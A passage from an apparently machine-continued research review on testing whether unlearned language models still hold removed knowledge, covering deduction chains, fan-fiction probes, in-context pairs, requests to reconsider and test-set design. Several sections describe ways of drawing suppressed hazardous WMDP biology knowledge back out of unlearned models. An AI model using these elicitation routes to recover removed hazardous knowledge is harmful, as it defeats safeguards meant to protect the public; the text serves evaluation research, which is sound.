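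Even these rules are not strictly logical. One of them infers that a woman's husband's child is also her child, which is false for stepchildren. Real knowledge has many more connections that make a fact likely without proving it. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (a different work from the one of the same title by Reisizadeh and colleagues), tried to include them. They removed 200 real facts from each of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They then asked the unlearned models about related facts, up to three steps away, and kept those that the models confirmed with enough confidence. A separate and more capable model, OpenAI's o4-mini, rated from 0 to 5 how certainly one could infer the removed fact from the ones that were left. Effectiveness is the average of

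(rating before − rating after) / rating before

They compared this with the effectiveness they measured when they gave the judge only the removed fact and the model's confidence in it. Including the related facts lowered effectiveness by at least 20% in 33 of 40 combinations of model, method and training setup. Many of these percentages come from very small numbers. A fall from 0.037 to −0.003, for instance, counts as 108%. The absolute drop was below 0.2 in 39 of the 40 combinations. In one of the more successful runs, NPO's effectiveness fell from 0.690 to 0.585.

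The judge's inferences can be loose. In one example from Wei and colleagues, the removed fact is that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model retained the facts that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns the building, and the judge inferred the removed fact from these. The inference is plausible, but a property company can own buildings by many architects. Wei and colleagues found that the judge's ratings agreed closely with those of three PhD students, and they saw no sign of outside knowledge in its reasoning on 50 facts. They could also have had the judge rate false statements about the same firm, to see how often it finds support for them. The test measures what a capable attacker could infer from the model's answers, and the unlearned model might not make the same inference itself.

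### How far removal should reach

If deducible facts count as leaks, the developer has to remove permitted knowledge as well. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, measured the harm this does to models that had learned about Harry Potter in ordinary training. They picked the 100 facts with the most lines of reasoning leading to them. They removed either these facts alone, the facts with all the supporting facts they could find, or the facts with a "minimum cut". The cut is the set of supporting facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every known line of reasoning. A fact has a higher weight if the model is more confident of it.

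The table shows results for NPO with a retain loss. The support score is 0 if every line of reasoning is as strong as before and 1 if all are broken. The neighboring facts played no part in the reasoning.

| Removed | Support broken, Qwen3.5-27B | Neighboring answers unchanged | Support broken, Gemma4-31B | Neighboring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target facts only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
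| Targets and all support | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

The cut broke most of the support on Qwen, with moderate side effects, but left much of it intact on Gemma. With gradient ascent on Qwen, 75% of neighboring answers stayed the same after the cut, only slightly more than the 71% when all the support was removed. The approach also worked less well on longer lists, with the average support score on Qwen falling from 0.99 for 50 target facts to 0.73 for 200.

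Whether this loss is acceptable depends on the developer's goal. If the goal is to match a reference model, deducible facts are not a problem. A reference model whose training data never stated that Ron and Ginny are siblings, but did name their parents, would still give the right answer. If the unlearned model does the same, its residual access is zero and unlearning has succeeded. By this standard, deep unlearning removes too much, because it also removes facts that the model was allowed to retain.

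Shah and colleagues argue that users and regulators care whether protected content is inaccessible, not which phrasing brings it out. For a developer who wants to keep dangerous answers from users, an answer does the same harm whether the model remembered it or deduced it. But if the supporting facts are in any textbook and the deduction is short, removing those facts from the model would do little to stop an attacker and would take ordinary knowledge away from everyone else. The case for removing them is stronger when the deduction is long and needs expertise, because then the model's reasoning gives the attacker help they lack. As models get better at reasoning, they can deduce more from the same facts, so the list of facts to remove would grow.

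There is little evidence on how these trade-offs work out for hazardous subjects. Almost all the experiments with chains and deductions use famous people, invented families or novels. Shah and colleagues warn that their method works poorly on expert knowledge like that in WMDP, because models struggle to give consistent answers about it. The program needs reliable answers before unlearning to draw the map from which it generates its questions. Qian and colleagues list WMDP as a benchmark with no multi-step questions. The closest test to an alias test on WMDP is the rewording with defined variables, which had little effect when Jang and colleagues tested ELM. But the prompt has to define each variable, so the usual cue may still have been there.

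## Placing the question in unusual settings

Out-of-context probing means checking whether knowledge shows up in text or tasks outside its usual subject. Suppose a knitter is making a blanket in honor of Marit Oduya's *The Salt Ledger* and wants each stripe to have as many rows as a stanza has lines. The task is about knitting, but a correct answer depends on the fact that the stanzas have seven lines. Prompts that use an alias or a chain of facts change how they refer to their subject, but they are still recognizably about literature or biology.

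Despite its similar name, out-of-context reasoning is something a model does, not a way of testing one. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses the term for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that takes real reasoning, none of which appears in the prompt or the reply. One example is immediately naming the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. For capability removal, the important case is a fact that no single training document states. If a library catalog lists *The Salt Ledger* at 140 lines and a review mentions its 20 stanzas, a model trained on both could conclude that each stanza has seven lines.

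A correct blanket pattern doesn't show where the number seven came from. The model may have retained a statement from its training data or inferred the number from other documents, or the knitter's request may have contained a hint.

### A novel and its fan fiction

In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that seems to have forgotten a novel also seems to have forgotten stories based on it. They trained Llama-3-8B on 12 fantasy novels and fan fiction about them, then used NPO to make it unlearn one novel, with the other 11 as the retain set. The unlearned novel came out after Llama's original training ended, so the model could not have been trained on it earlier.

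Jia and colleagues scored each sentence of the fan fiction with Min-K% Prob, which measures how probable the model finds a sentence's least probable tokens. If even those are fairly probable, the model has probably seen the text in training, so a low score should mean that unlearning succeeded. Sentences whose activations resembled the novel's got low scores, but those with more distant activations got higher scores, as if unlearning had missed them. They consider this a fault in the measure, because all of the fan fiction builds on the novel.

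The example is weaker than it sounds because the model was also trained on the fan fiction, which was in neither the forget set nor the retain set. A reference model trained on the fan fiction but not the novel would still learn about the characters. Also, a sentence in which someone closes a door contains nothing from the novel, even if it comes from a story that does.

For their main experiment, Jia and colleagues replaced the fan fiction with sentences written by a program. The program further trains a copy of the original model on the forget set, then writes sentences and rewords them until their activations are far from those of the forget set. It keeps the fluent sentences that the extra training made more probable. Jia and colleagues argue that such sentences must contain something a model can learn from the forget set.

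They tested three models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B) with three forget sets: the novel, a collection of toxic online comments, and the WMDP biology papers. Using NPO and RMU on each pairing gave 18 unlearned models, and they scored each model with seven measures of forgetting. None of the measures asks the model a question. Most depend on how probable the model finds a text, and one on how much of it the model can be made to reproduce. For each combination they calculated

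*d* = (mean score on related text − mean score on forget set) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation is the typical spread of scores within the two sets. The scores counted as disagreeing if *d* was above 0.5 or below −0.5. If the scores follow bell curves, a *d* of 0.5 means that a random related sentence looks less forgotten than a random forget-set sentence 64% of the time. The scores disagreed in 77 of 126 combinations (61.1%).

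| Forget set | Combinations | Related text looks less forgotten | Related text looks more forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 42 | 38 | 0 |
| Toxic comments | 42 | 15 | 2 |
| WMDP biology | 42 | 15 | 7 |

Each comparison used 100 sentences from each set, which gives *d* a standard error of about 0.14, so random noise can't explain most of the disagreements. But the program looked for distant sentences, so the 61.1% disagreement rate doesn't apply to ordinary related text. When Jia and colleagues relaxed the required distance to the average distance within the forget set, Llama's *d* values were mostly below 1 and some were near zero. They describe the program as a search for counterexamples, and one counterexample is enough to show that a measure can be misleading.

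The result also depends on the measure. On WMDP biology, the related text looked less forgotten for all six models when measured by its probability, though the difference was not always large enough to count as a disagreement. When Jia and colleagues divided the probability score by a measure of how well the sentence compresses, the same text looked more forgotten for all six.

It is harder to tell whether the models still had the knowledge. Unlearning can make forget-set text less probable than it would be for a model that never read it, as happened in Kaleem's experiments. Related text would then look less forgotten by comparison, even if the model had lost everything it learned from the novel. Some of the gap may also have existed before unlearning, since models often assign higher probability to machine-written sentences than to a novelist's. Jia and colleagues had no reference model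 and compared the scores only in unlearned models, so they can't rule out either explanation. Their results do show that a low score on the forget set doesn't guarantee a low score on related text.

### Whether related text was meant to go

Whether a high score on related text counts as a failure depends on what the developer wanted to remove. Jia and colleagues distinguish two goals. Data-level deletion should produce a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on particular texts. Knowledge-level deletion should remove all knowledge and behavior that a model could learn or derive from those texts. They associate the first with privacy and the second with copyright and safety. Someone who asks a company to delete their home address wants that record gone, so a test on related text would be irrelevant.

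The case for testing related text is strong when the knowledge is hazardous, because the forget set is only a sample of the subject. Li and colleagues wanted to make models safer by removing knowledge found in PubMed papers, and a model that forgot those papers but could still explain their contents would be no safer. Jia and colleagues add that a good measure should report the worst result over the forget set and related text, even if the fault lies with the unlearning method.

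"Everything a model could derive" from a text has no clear limit. A model could learn how to write dialogue from a fantasy novel, and hardly anyone would want to remove that. The novel's plot may also appear in reviews, so a reference model that was never trained on the novel could still learn it, which would be acceptable under data-level deletion. Knowledge-level deletion has no such convenient reference model, because to build one the developer would first have to find every text that contains the knowledge.

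Diamant and colleagues score related material the opposite way, treating its loss as damage. For *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, they had GPT-5.2 write 100 safe questions in biology and 100 in cybersecurity, each close in subject to the WMDP questions. Unlearning with RMU lowered accuracy on the safe biology questions from 98% to 47% for Zephyr-7B and from 100% to 26% for Llama-3-8B. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on MMLU fell by only about one point.

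A developer who wanted to remove everything near the hazardous material might welcome those drops, but a virologist who uses the model would not. The questions are probably easier than Diamant and colleagues intended, since small models got nearly all of them right before unlearning but only 66% to 69% of the WMDP biology questions. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions but not the biology ones. Even so, a fall of 51 points on easy questions is a serious loss, and MMLU scores barely reflected it.

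The conflict would be smaller if developers listed in advance which pieces of knowledge should be removed. Jia and colleagues recommend tests that use sets of examples depending on the same piece of knowledge. For the stanza length of *The Salt Ledger*, such a set could include the quiz item, the composer's request and the knitter's blanket, but not a question about Oduya's birthplace. Jia and colleagues also accept that it may be impossible to evaluate knowledge-level deletion faithfully, in which case unlearning may be the wrong tool for copyright or safety.

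### Facts that no document states

Data filtering faces a related difficulty, because a developer can delete every statement of a fact and still leave the evidence for it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) used harmless facts to test whether models could piece together such evidence. They gave five large cities labels such as "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 to predict their distances and directions from known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away. Each training run had 25,225 examples, none of which named or described any of the five cities.

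When Treutlein and colleagues asked the trained models which city a label stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average, compared with 20% for picking one of the five options at random. The models could also use what they had inferred. Given a choice between a food from the hidden city's country and foods from neighboring countries, they assigned a 57% probability to the right one.

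The models seem to have inferred the cities during training. When Treutlein and colleagues instead put up to 200 of the examples in a prompt for a GPT-3.5 that had not been trained on them, it did no better than their baselines. In other tasks, models inferred how biased a coin was from single flips and wrote definitions of simple mathematical functions from pairs of inputs and outputs.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old. Treutlein and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two. They still thought models of that time were unlikely to infer real hazardous facts, which would need much more complex reasoning. They trained the models on thousands of examples about a few hidden values, whereas ordinary training data would scatter the evidence among millions of unrelated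 documents.

Later results are mixed. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) covers several of them, including a model that learned to give nineteenth-century bird names and then acted as if it were the nineteenth century. But in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models that had learned pairs of invented facts recalled each fact perfectly but did no better than chance on questions that combined the two, unless they wrote out their reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested simpler steps, such as concluding that *a* is less than *c* after training on *a* < *b* and *b* < *c*. Models mostly beat chance but were inconsistent.

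Models do better with facts from ordinary training. Greenblatt (2025) found in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* that Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions without writing anything first. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. These questions require a different skill from identifying the hidden cities, because each fact appears somewhere in the training data and the model only has to combine them.

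A developer who filters training data to remove a subject may miss documents that imply a fact only in combination, because none of them is about that subject. A broader filter would discard more harmless documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* has a precision of only 44% when set to catch 98% of the unwanted documents, which means that more than half of the documents it flags are harmless.

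A filtered model that knows a removed fact may have inferred it, or the fact may have remained in the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted text often sits inside otherwise harmless documents, and that early language models sometimes had knowledge that seemed absent from their training data, such as basic French. An experimenter would have to search the filtered data for stray statements of the fact before concluding that the model had inferred it.

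Filtered models have shown little sign of such inference so far. O'Brien and colleagues' model with the strong filter scored at chance on the fill-in biology questions, but it has only 6.9 billion parameters, and a more capable model might infer more. A filtered model that did infer a fact would also be a misleading reference model. An unlearned model that could supply the fact equally well would have zero residual access, even though a user could get the fact from either model.

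### What the surrounding text supplies

An experimenter can also keep the question the same and change the text before it. Adding a passage, a few answered questions or a conversation might bring out knowledge that the bare question doesn't, but it might also reveal the answer. Suppose the prompt begins with a note that Oduya modeled *The Salt Ledger* on Chaucer's *Troilus and Criseyde*. Chaucer's poem is in rhyme royal, and a model that has learned this could pick the right option even if its training data never mentioned Oduya.

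A reference model can separate the two effects. If *U* is the unlearned model's accuracy and *O* the reference model's, the gain that comes from knowledge the model kept is roughly

(*U* with the note − *U* without it) − (*O* with the note − *O* without it)

If the note raises the unlearned model's score from 25% to 60% and the reference model's from 25% to 50%, the note itself accounts for about 25 points of the unlearned model's 35-point gain, and retained knowledge for about 10. This estimate assumes that both models can use the note equally well. An unlearned model may process text on the subject badly, as the circuit-broken models did in the open-book test, and the subtraction would then understate how much knowledge it had retained.

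Diamant and colleagues had no reference model, so they varied how closely the added text was related to the WMDP questions, using passages of different lengths from the forget set, the retain set and Wikipedia. A passage from the forget set may contain the answer, since the biology questions draw on papers in that set, so a higher score with such a passage would be hard to interpret. They report the passage results only as graphs.

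They give exact scores for the tests that placed question-answer pairs before each question. The pairs came from WMDP, from their own safe questions on nearby topics, or from MMLU's high school and college biology questions. The table shows accuracy on WMDP biology for the two models unlearned with ELM, which trains a model to write like a novice.

| Model | No pairs | WMDP pairs | Safe nearby pairs | School and college pairs |
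|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, original | 65.9% | 65.0% | 64.2% | 63.6% |
| Zephyr, ELM | 26.6% | 39.7% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
| Share of the original's advantage over guessing | 4% | 37% | 56% | 80% |
| Llama, original | 69.1% | 70.9% | 70.2% | 67.6% |
| Llama, ELM | 33.2% | 29.6% | 34.3% | 39.1% |
| Share of the original's advantage over guessing | 19% | 10% | 20% | 33% |

The WMDP pairs helped least, and on Llama they lowered the score. They are closest to the questions, so they should have helped most if the pairs had supplied the missing knowledge. School biology is unlikely to answer many WMDP questions, so most of Zephyr's rise to 55.8% must come from knowledge that ELM had left in place. All the pairs had the same format, so practice with the question format doesn't explain the differences between the columns. A likely explanation is that text close to the forget set keeps the knowledge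 suppressed, as it may have done with Jang and colleagues' worked examples from WMDP.

ELM had suppressed harmless knowledge along with the hazardous kind. Zephyr's accuracy on the safe biology questions was 28% after ELM. It rose to 77% with WMDP pairs and to 93% with other safe pairs.

For the other four methods (RMU, NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad, a form of gradient ascent that avoids changes likely to harm the retain set), the pairs drew out almost none of the removed knowledge. Diamant and colleagues conclude that added pairs generally fail to recover knowledge. But on the safe biology questions, with other safe questions as the pairs, all eight models unlearned with these methods scored exactly 25.0%. Eight models guessing on 100 questions would almost never all get the same score. They were probably giving the same letter to every question, in which case their scores don't measure their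 knowledge of biology.

The WMDP results show a similar pattern. Half of the eight models' scores with added pairs were either 24.67% or 24.74%, which is 314 or 315 right answers out of 1,273. Another test suggests that at least one of the models still had the knowledge. Llama with SimNPO scored 24.7% with every kind of pair, but 60.1% with an optimized string. Feng and colleagues warned about this kind of string, which may itself carry some answers.

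Diamant and colleagues dropped an automated prompt writer, which sometimes stated the answer in its prompts. They could detect this by checking whether the model had repeated a fact from the prompt, but they found no reliable way to detect vaguer hints.

### Asking the model to think again

In their March 2026 study of multi-turn conversation, Pan and Wang found a way to stop a model from repeating the same answer letter. After the model answered each WMDP biology question, they responded in one of three ways: they told it when its answer was wrong, told it so and barred it from choosing that letter again, or simply asked it to reconsider.

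These responses supply different amounts of information. Telling a model that its answer is wrong rules out one option, so a guess among the other three is right 33% of the time. A guessing model would get 25% of the questions right at first and a third of the rest on the second try, for a total of 50%. Pan and Wang asked the model to reconsider after both right and wrong answers, so the request provides no information about which option is correct, and chance stays at 25%.

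The last column of the table covers only the questions that the model initially got wrong. GD (gradient descent) here means continued training on the retain set.

| Model | First answer | After a request to reconsider | Second try, first letter barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 66.9% | 65.5% | 48.9% |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 25.0% | 41.5% | 67.5% |
| Llama, NPO with GD | 25.4% | 52.8% | 61.0% |
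| Llama, RMU | 26.9% | 26.8% | 36.8% |
| Zephyr, original | 62.8% | 55.3% | 51.4% |
| Zephyr, NPO with GD | 25.5% | 36.6% | 50.7% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 32.1% | 29.2% | 34.9% |

With NPO and GD, Llama's accuracy rose from chance to 52.8% after a request that contained no biology. This gave it about 69% of the original model's advantage over guessing. Llama changed its answer on 32.6% of the questions and its accuracy rose by 27.4 points, so at least 84% of the changes were from a wrong answer to the right one, compared with at most a third if it had switched letters at random.

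Barring the first letter had an even larger effect on Llama after gradient ascent. Its accuracy on second tries was 67.5%, compared with 48.9% for the original model, but the original was retrying only questions that were hard for it. Unlearning may have made one letter the top choice for nearly every question while leaving the order of the other three largely intact. In that case, a first-try score of 25% would not reflect most of the knowledge still in the model.

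However, these models had lost much more than biology. After gradient ascent or NPO, with or without continued training on the retain set, Pan and Wang's models scored between 23% and 30% on MMLU, compared with 55% to 57% for the originals. They could hardly answer multiple-choice questions on any subject. A request to reconsider probably restored some of that general ability, so we can learn little from the experiment about methods that suppress one subject without damaging the others.

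RMU preserved the models' other knowledge, with MMLU scores of 54% to 55%, and its models barely changed under any of the three responses. When told its answer was wrong, Llama with RMU chose a different letter only 18% of the time. Pan and Wang attribute this stability to rigid behavior rather than erased knowledge. As evidence, they found that stronger unlearning with gradient ascent or NPO reduced both the recovery of knowledge and how often the models changed an answer. That makes rigidity plausible for RMU, but the accuracy of its second tries was also close to chance, so this test found no clear sign of remaining knowledge.

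### Conversations on another subject

In a second experiment, Pan and Wang had each model answer five questions before the one they scored. A program acted as the user, confirming right answers and correcting wrong ones. The five questions came from WMDP biology or from sociology, with or without answer options. The sociology conversations serve as a control, because their corrections can't supply any biology. The table shows accuracy on the final WMDP question. KL marks models that Pan and Wang had also trained to keep their output on the retain set close to the original model's.

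| Model | No conversation | Biology, options | Biology, open | Sociology, options | Sociology, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 67.3% | 73.9% | 73.1% | 69.0% | 70.5% |
| Llama, NPO with KL | 25.8% | 33.0% | 32.4% | 33.4% | 30.6% |
| Llama, RMU | 27.2% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 28.6% | 28.0% |
| Zephyr, original | 62.5% | 66.2% | 66.0% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| Zephyr, NPO with KL | 25.0% | 35.0% | 24.8% | 26.1% | 24.7% |
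| Zephyr, RMU | 31.0% | 25.3% | 26.5% | 29.9% | 30.0% |

For Llama with NPO, a conversation about sociology helped as much as one about biology, so the 7.6-point gain can't come from biology in the conversation. The sociology conversation also raised this model's MMLU score by 8.5 points, from 28.4% to 36.9%. It seems to have made the model better at answering multiple-choice questions in general, so that some of its remaining biology knowledge showed in its answers.

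The result for Zephyr with NPO is harder to interpret. The model gained ten points from biology questions with options and only one from sociology questions with options. The extra nine points could come from retained knowledge that the topic of biology brought out, or from useful hints in the five corrected answers. The open biology questions contained the same facts and had no effect, which is evidence against the hint explanation unless the model could use the hints only in a familiar format. Giving the same conversation to a reference model would show which explanation is correct.

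Pan and Wang also replaced the conversation with five fixed questions and their correct answers. This helped more than the conversation did on multiple-choice biology questions, where Llama with NPO and KL reached 37.6%, compared with 33.0%. Without the answer options, it reached 26.4%, compared with 32.4% after the open conversation. The effect of a model's own earlier replies therefore depends on the format as well as the subject.

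Biology conversations had the opposite effect on the RMU models, lowering their biology scores and making them fail on other subjects too. Llama with RMU fell from 55.2% to 23.0% on MMLU after five biology questions but rose to 60.9% after five sociology questions. This fits Dang and colleagues' account of forget-set words as triggers. Related text before a question can therefore hide knowledge as well as supply it, and an RMU model that fails after a biology passage may still contain the knowledge needed to answer.

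## How to build a test set with the usual cues absent

A score can change on an altered prompt because the knowledge survived, but also because the question is harder, the model guessed correctly or the model is damaged. A tester can rule out many of these other causes by choosing the facts carefully and giving the same prompts to more than one model. Researchers have used each of the precautions below, but seldom together.

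### Deciding what counts as removed

A tester should list the facts that the model was supposed to lose before writing any prompts. Otherwise, a right answer may rely on a fact that nobody tried to remove. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) had this problem with WMDP when testing their unlearning method in *SHRED*. The method, which shares the paper's name, lowers the probability of the least predictable tokens in the forget set, such as names and dates, and leaves the rest alone. It can therefore remove a fact only if the forget set contains it.

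To see how often that was so, they searched each subject's forget set for the longer words (at least seven characters) in the correct answer to each WMDP question on that subject. At least one of the words turned up for 92.9% of the biology questions, but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. The high figure for biology makes sense because that forget set includes the papers the questions were based on.

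Even 46.1% may be too high. Hu, Rostami and colleagues read the first five cybersecurity matches and found four to be incidental. In one of these, the document was about something else and shared only a common word with the answer. In the fifth match, the document explained a similar procedure, which could have helped with the answer. They estimate that 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity questions test knowledge taught in the forget set. This estimate is very rough, because one genuine match in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 70%. The search could also miss answers made up of short words or numbers.

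SHRED lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity questions by only about 3 to 5 points, much less than RMU did. Hu, Rostami and colleagues attribute RMU's larger effect to its disrupting the whole subject, including material outside the forget set. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous skill may prefer this broader effect. If a model still answers a reworded cybersecurity question after unlearning, the unlearning may have suppressed the fact only for the usual wording, or it may never have affected the fact at all. A tester can distinguish these cases by marking which items the forget set covers and scoring them separately.

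*From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) avoids the coverage problem by starting from the forget set and writing questions to fit it. Its program, LUCID, converts the forget and retain texts in MUSE into short statements such as (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School), then drops every forget-set statement that also appears in the retain set. A language model writes roughly four questions for each remaining statement, using the original passage as a guide.

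| | News | Harry Potter novels |
|---|---|---|
| Facts found in the forget set | 24,763 | 41,123 |
| Facts left after dropping those also in the retain set | 16,912 | 27,254 |
| Remaining facts covered by MUSE's own questions | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Questions written by LUCID | 69,609 | 111,855 |
| Questions the model answered before unlearning | 34% | 34% |

About a third of the facts in each forget set also appeared in the retain set, so unlearning was not meant to remove them. After gradient ascent, a model reproduced the full correct answer to about 17% of the news questions on these shared facts, but to only 5% of the others. Leaving the shared facts in the test set would therefore have counted many permitted answers as failures of unlearning. LUCID probably misses some of the overlap, because it drops a statement only if the same names and relation appear in both lists.

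*DUSK* (2025) is a benchmark built around overlapping documents. After unlearning, the model should still know facts that appear in both the forget set and the retain set, but it should no longer be able to reproduce the exact wording of the forget-set document.

### Keeping questions the original model can answer

Jiang and colleagues report finding about a thousand times as many cases of remembered knowledge with LUCID as with MUSE's own questions. Most of that increase comes from asking roughly a thousand times as many questions. Before unlearning, the model answered only about a third of LUCID's questions, even by the more lenient of their two scoring rules, so the other two-thirds can't show whether unlearning removed anything.

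The tester should first give every prompt to the original model, in the exact form the test will use, as Skow and colleagues did for each language.

A single correct answer to a multiple-choice question is weak evidence that a model knows the answer. Suppose a model knows 40 of 100 answers and guesses the rest, getting 15 right by luck. The tester keeps the 55 questions it answered correctly. Even if unlearning removes nothing, it may disturb the model enough that it guesses again on those 15 questions and misses about 11 of them. A fifth of the kept questions would then look forgotten. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule that counts a fact as known only if the model gives it consistently across repeated samples.

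Checking what the model knows also matters for the unlearning itself. Kim and colleagues trained a model on some of the facts about 20 TOFU authors and then applied gradient ascent. When the forget set contained only facts that the model knew, the average probability of right answers about other authors fell to 0.66. When it also contained facts that the model had never learned, that probability fell to 0.41.

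### Changing one cue at a time

If a tester translates a question, removes its options and replaces its technical terms at once, they can't tell which change raised the score. Skow and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the language of the question and the language of the answer separately.

Testing only single changes can miss suppression, though. Suppose that either English or technical terms are enough to suppress what a model knows about Marit Oduya. The model would fail a French question with technical terms and a plain English one, and would answer only a plain French one. The tester therefore also needs a version with all the changes. If the model answers that version, the tester can put the cues back one at a time to see which suppress the answer. With five cues, this starts with seven versions of each question (the original, five single changes and one with all five), compared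 with 32 for every combination.

### Testing knowledge that the model should keep

Kim and colleagues show that general damage can easily be mistaken for forgetting. In the run where the forget set contained only facts the model knew, they left out some other facts it knew about the same 20 authors. Before unlearning, the model gave every correct answer a probability above 0.99.

| Facts | Probability after unlearning |
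|---|---|
| In the forget set | 0.31 |
| Same authors, not in the forget set | 0.62 |
| Other authors | 0.66 |

Most of the drop in the middle row was general damage rather than forgetting that had spread to everything about the targeted authors. The probability fell almost as far for authors whom nobody had tried to remove. About half of the drop for the forget-set facts was general damage too. Kim and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the change on other authors from the change on the facts of interest.

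Every altered form of a question needs the same correction. Pan and Wang paraphrased and translated both the questions their system should refuse and those it should answer. Without the answerable questions, a system that refused everything in Portuguese would get a perfect score.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) created a benchmark called BLUR (unrelated to the unlearning method of the same name), part of which joins a question about removed material to one about retained material. For example, a prompt might ask what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised and then ask about a kingdom in another fantasy series. They measured the share of the original model's answer to the retained question that the unlearned model reproduced. After gradient ascent on Harry Potter, this share was 31% when they asked the retained question alone and 14% when they asked both together.

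The paper doesn't report the same comparison for the original model. In one of its examples, the original model also worded its answer differently when it had two questions to answer, so unlearning probably didn't cause all of the drop.

The other part of BLUR takes ordinary MMLU questions and replaces a wrong option with a term from the forget set. The right answer stays the same, and finding it doesn't require the removed knowledge. Accuracy after RMU fell from 61% to 50%, but it changed by less than two points after gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB (another unlearning method).

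This test is the reverse of an atypical-context prompt, and it helps to run both. If a cue spoils answers to unrelated questions and removed facts come back without it, the cue is very likely causing the suppression.

### Comparing with a model that never knew

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that unlearning should be judged against a model retrained without the forget set. Testers can also use this reference model to measure how much of a gain comes from the test itself. Hu, Rostami and colleagues trained several models on 40 of the 400 TOFU questions to be forgotten, then measured the average probability of the right answers across the forget set. That probability rose by 0.05 for the reference model, 0.15 after unlearning with SHRED, 0.47 with NPO and 0.67 with RMU.

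A reference model can also help check the test itself. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses retrained models, where the deletion is certain, to check whether an evaluator can still fail to detect it.

A confident wrong answer can be a sign that a model really lacks the knowledge. Hu, Rostami and colleagues asked a reference model for the birth date of Rajeev Majumdar, an invented author born on June 9, 1951. The model had never read about him, but it answered August 12, 1971 instead of refusing or saying that it didn't know.

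Marking a whole answer as right or wrong can hide a leak. The model unlearned with SHRED answered March 25, 1951, and the one unlearned with NPO answered April 17, 1951. The researchers count both answers as forgotten, yet both have the right year, though that may be a coincidence. Skow and colleagues had a language model split each correct answer into separate facts and judge whether the reply disclosed each one fully, partly or not at all.

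Gibberish replies need their own category. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) scores how natural a reply sounds separately from how far its meaning is from the removed answer, so that gibberish from a broken model doesn't count as forgetting.

### Keeping some changes hidden from the developer

A developer who knows how a test alters its prompts can train against those alterations. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) used one group of paraphrases for unlearning and another for testing. Choi and colleagues kept all their paraphrases of TOFU questions for testing.

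Holding back a whole kind of change to the prompt is a stronger precaution than holding back particular sentences. A method trained on five paraphrases of a question may handle a sixth because it has learned to deal with rewording, but still fail when the question is in Russian. The classifier that Pan and Wang tested failed in this way. Skow and colleagues scored their models in languages that the unlearning had never used. A tester could do the same with answer formats or indirect questions. Once a developer has adjusted the method in response to the results, those kinds of change are no longer hidden, and the next test needs new ones.

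### Having people check the items

Most researchers have a language model write the altered prompts. Choi and colleagues told theirs to keep the exact meaning and the same answer, add no information, and copy no more than three words in a row. One of the paraphrases still contained the clue "herself".

Automatic checks are unlikely to catch such a small clue. They can also miss errors in questions that read well. Jiang and colleagues checked LUCID's output by hand for 100 passages from each source. They rated 99% of the questions clear, but only 76% of the extracted news facts and 61% of the facts from the novels accurate. The recorded answers matched the passage 91% of the time for news and 84% for the novels. When the recorded answer doesn't match, a model that gives the true answer would be scored as having forgotten it. Keeping only questions where the original model gives the recorded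 answer will remove many of these errors.

The judge needs checking too. Skow and colleagues compared their judge with a person on 192 facts, and the two agreed on 82% of them, most often on complete leaks. The judge reported at least some disclosure 11 percentage points less often than the person did, so it probably missed many partial leaks. Translated items need a checker who reads both languages well, and few teams could find such readers for a benchmark as large as Skow and colleagues'.

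### Reporting the average and the worst case

Singh and colleagues wrote 15 paraphrases of each question and also asked each paraphrase after three unrelated questions and their answers. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every time. This rule suits privacy, where one successful prompt is enough to do harm. For knowledge the model should keep, they reported the average, since an ordinary user asks a question only once. *Learning What to Forget* follows the same practice.

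The strict rule gives a guessing model many chances to be right. With 15 independent guesses per question, a model with no knowledge would answer 98.7% of four-option questions correctly at least once. If each guess had only a 1% chance of being right, that share would fall to 14%. The strict rule is clearly unsuitable for multiple choice, even if guesses on similar prompts tend to agree. Singh and colleagues used open questions about obscure historical events, with names, dates and places as answers. They avoided TOFU partly because many of its questions have yes-or-no answers.

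Even with hard-to-guess answers, the strict rule raised measured accuracy by 31% for the original model and by up to 43% for the unlearned ones. Much of the increase after unlearning may therefore come from more tries. Using different rules for the two kinds of knowledge also makes their scores hard to compare. The original model scored 76.0% on the facts to be forgotten and 60.1% on the facts to be kept, although nothing had yet been removed. A tester should report the average and the worst case for both kinds of knowledge and every model, along with the number of variants tried.

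### One design worked through

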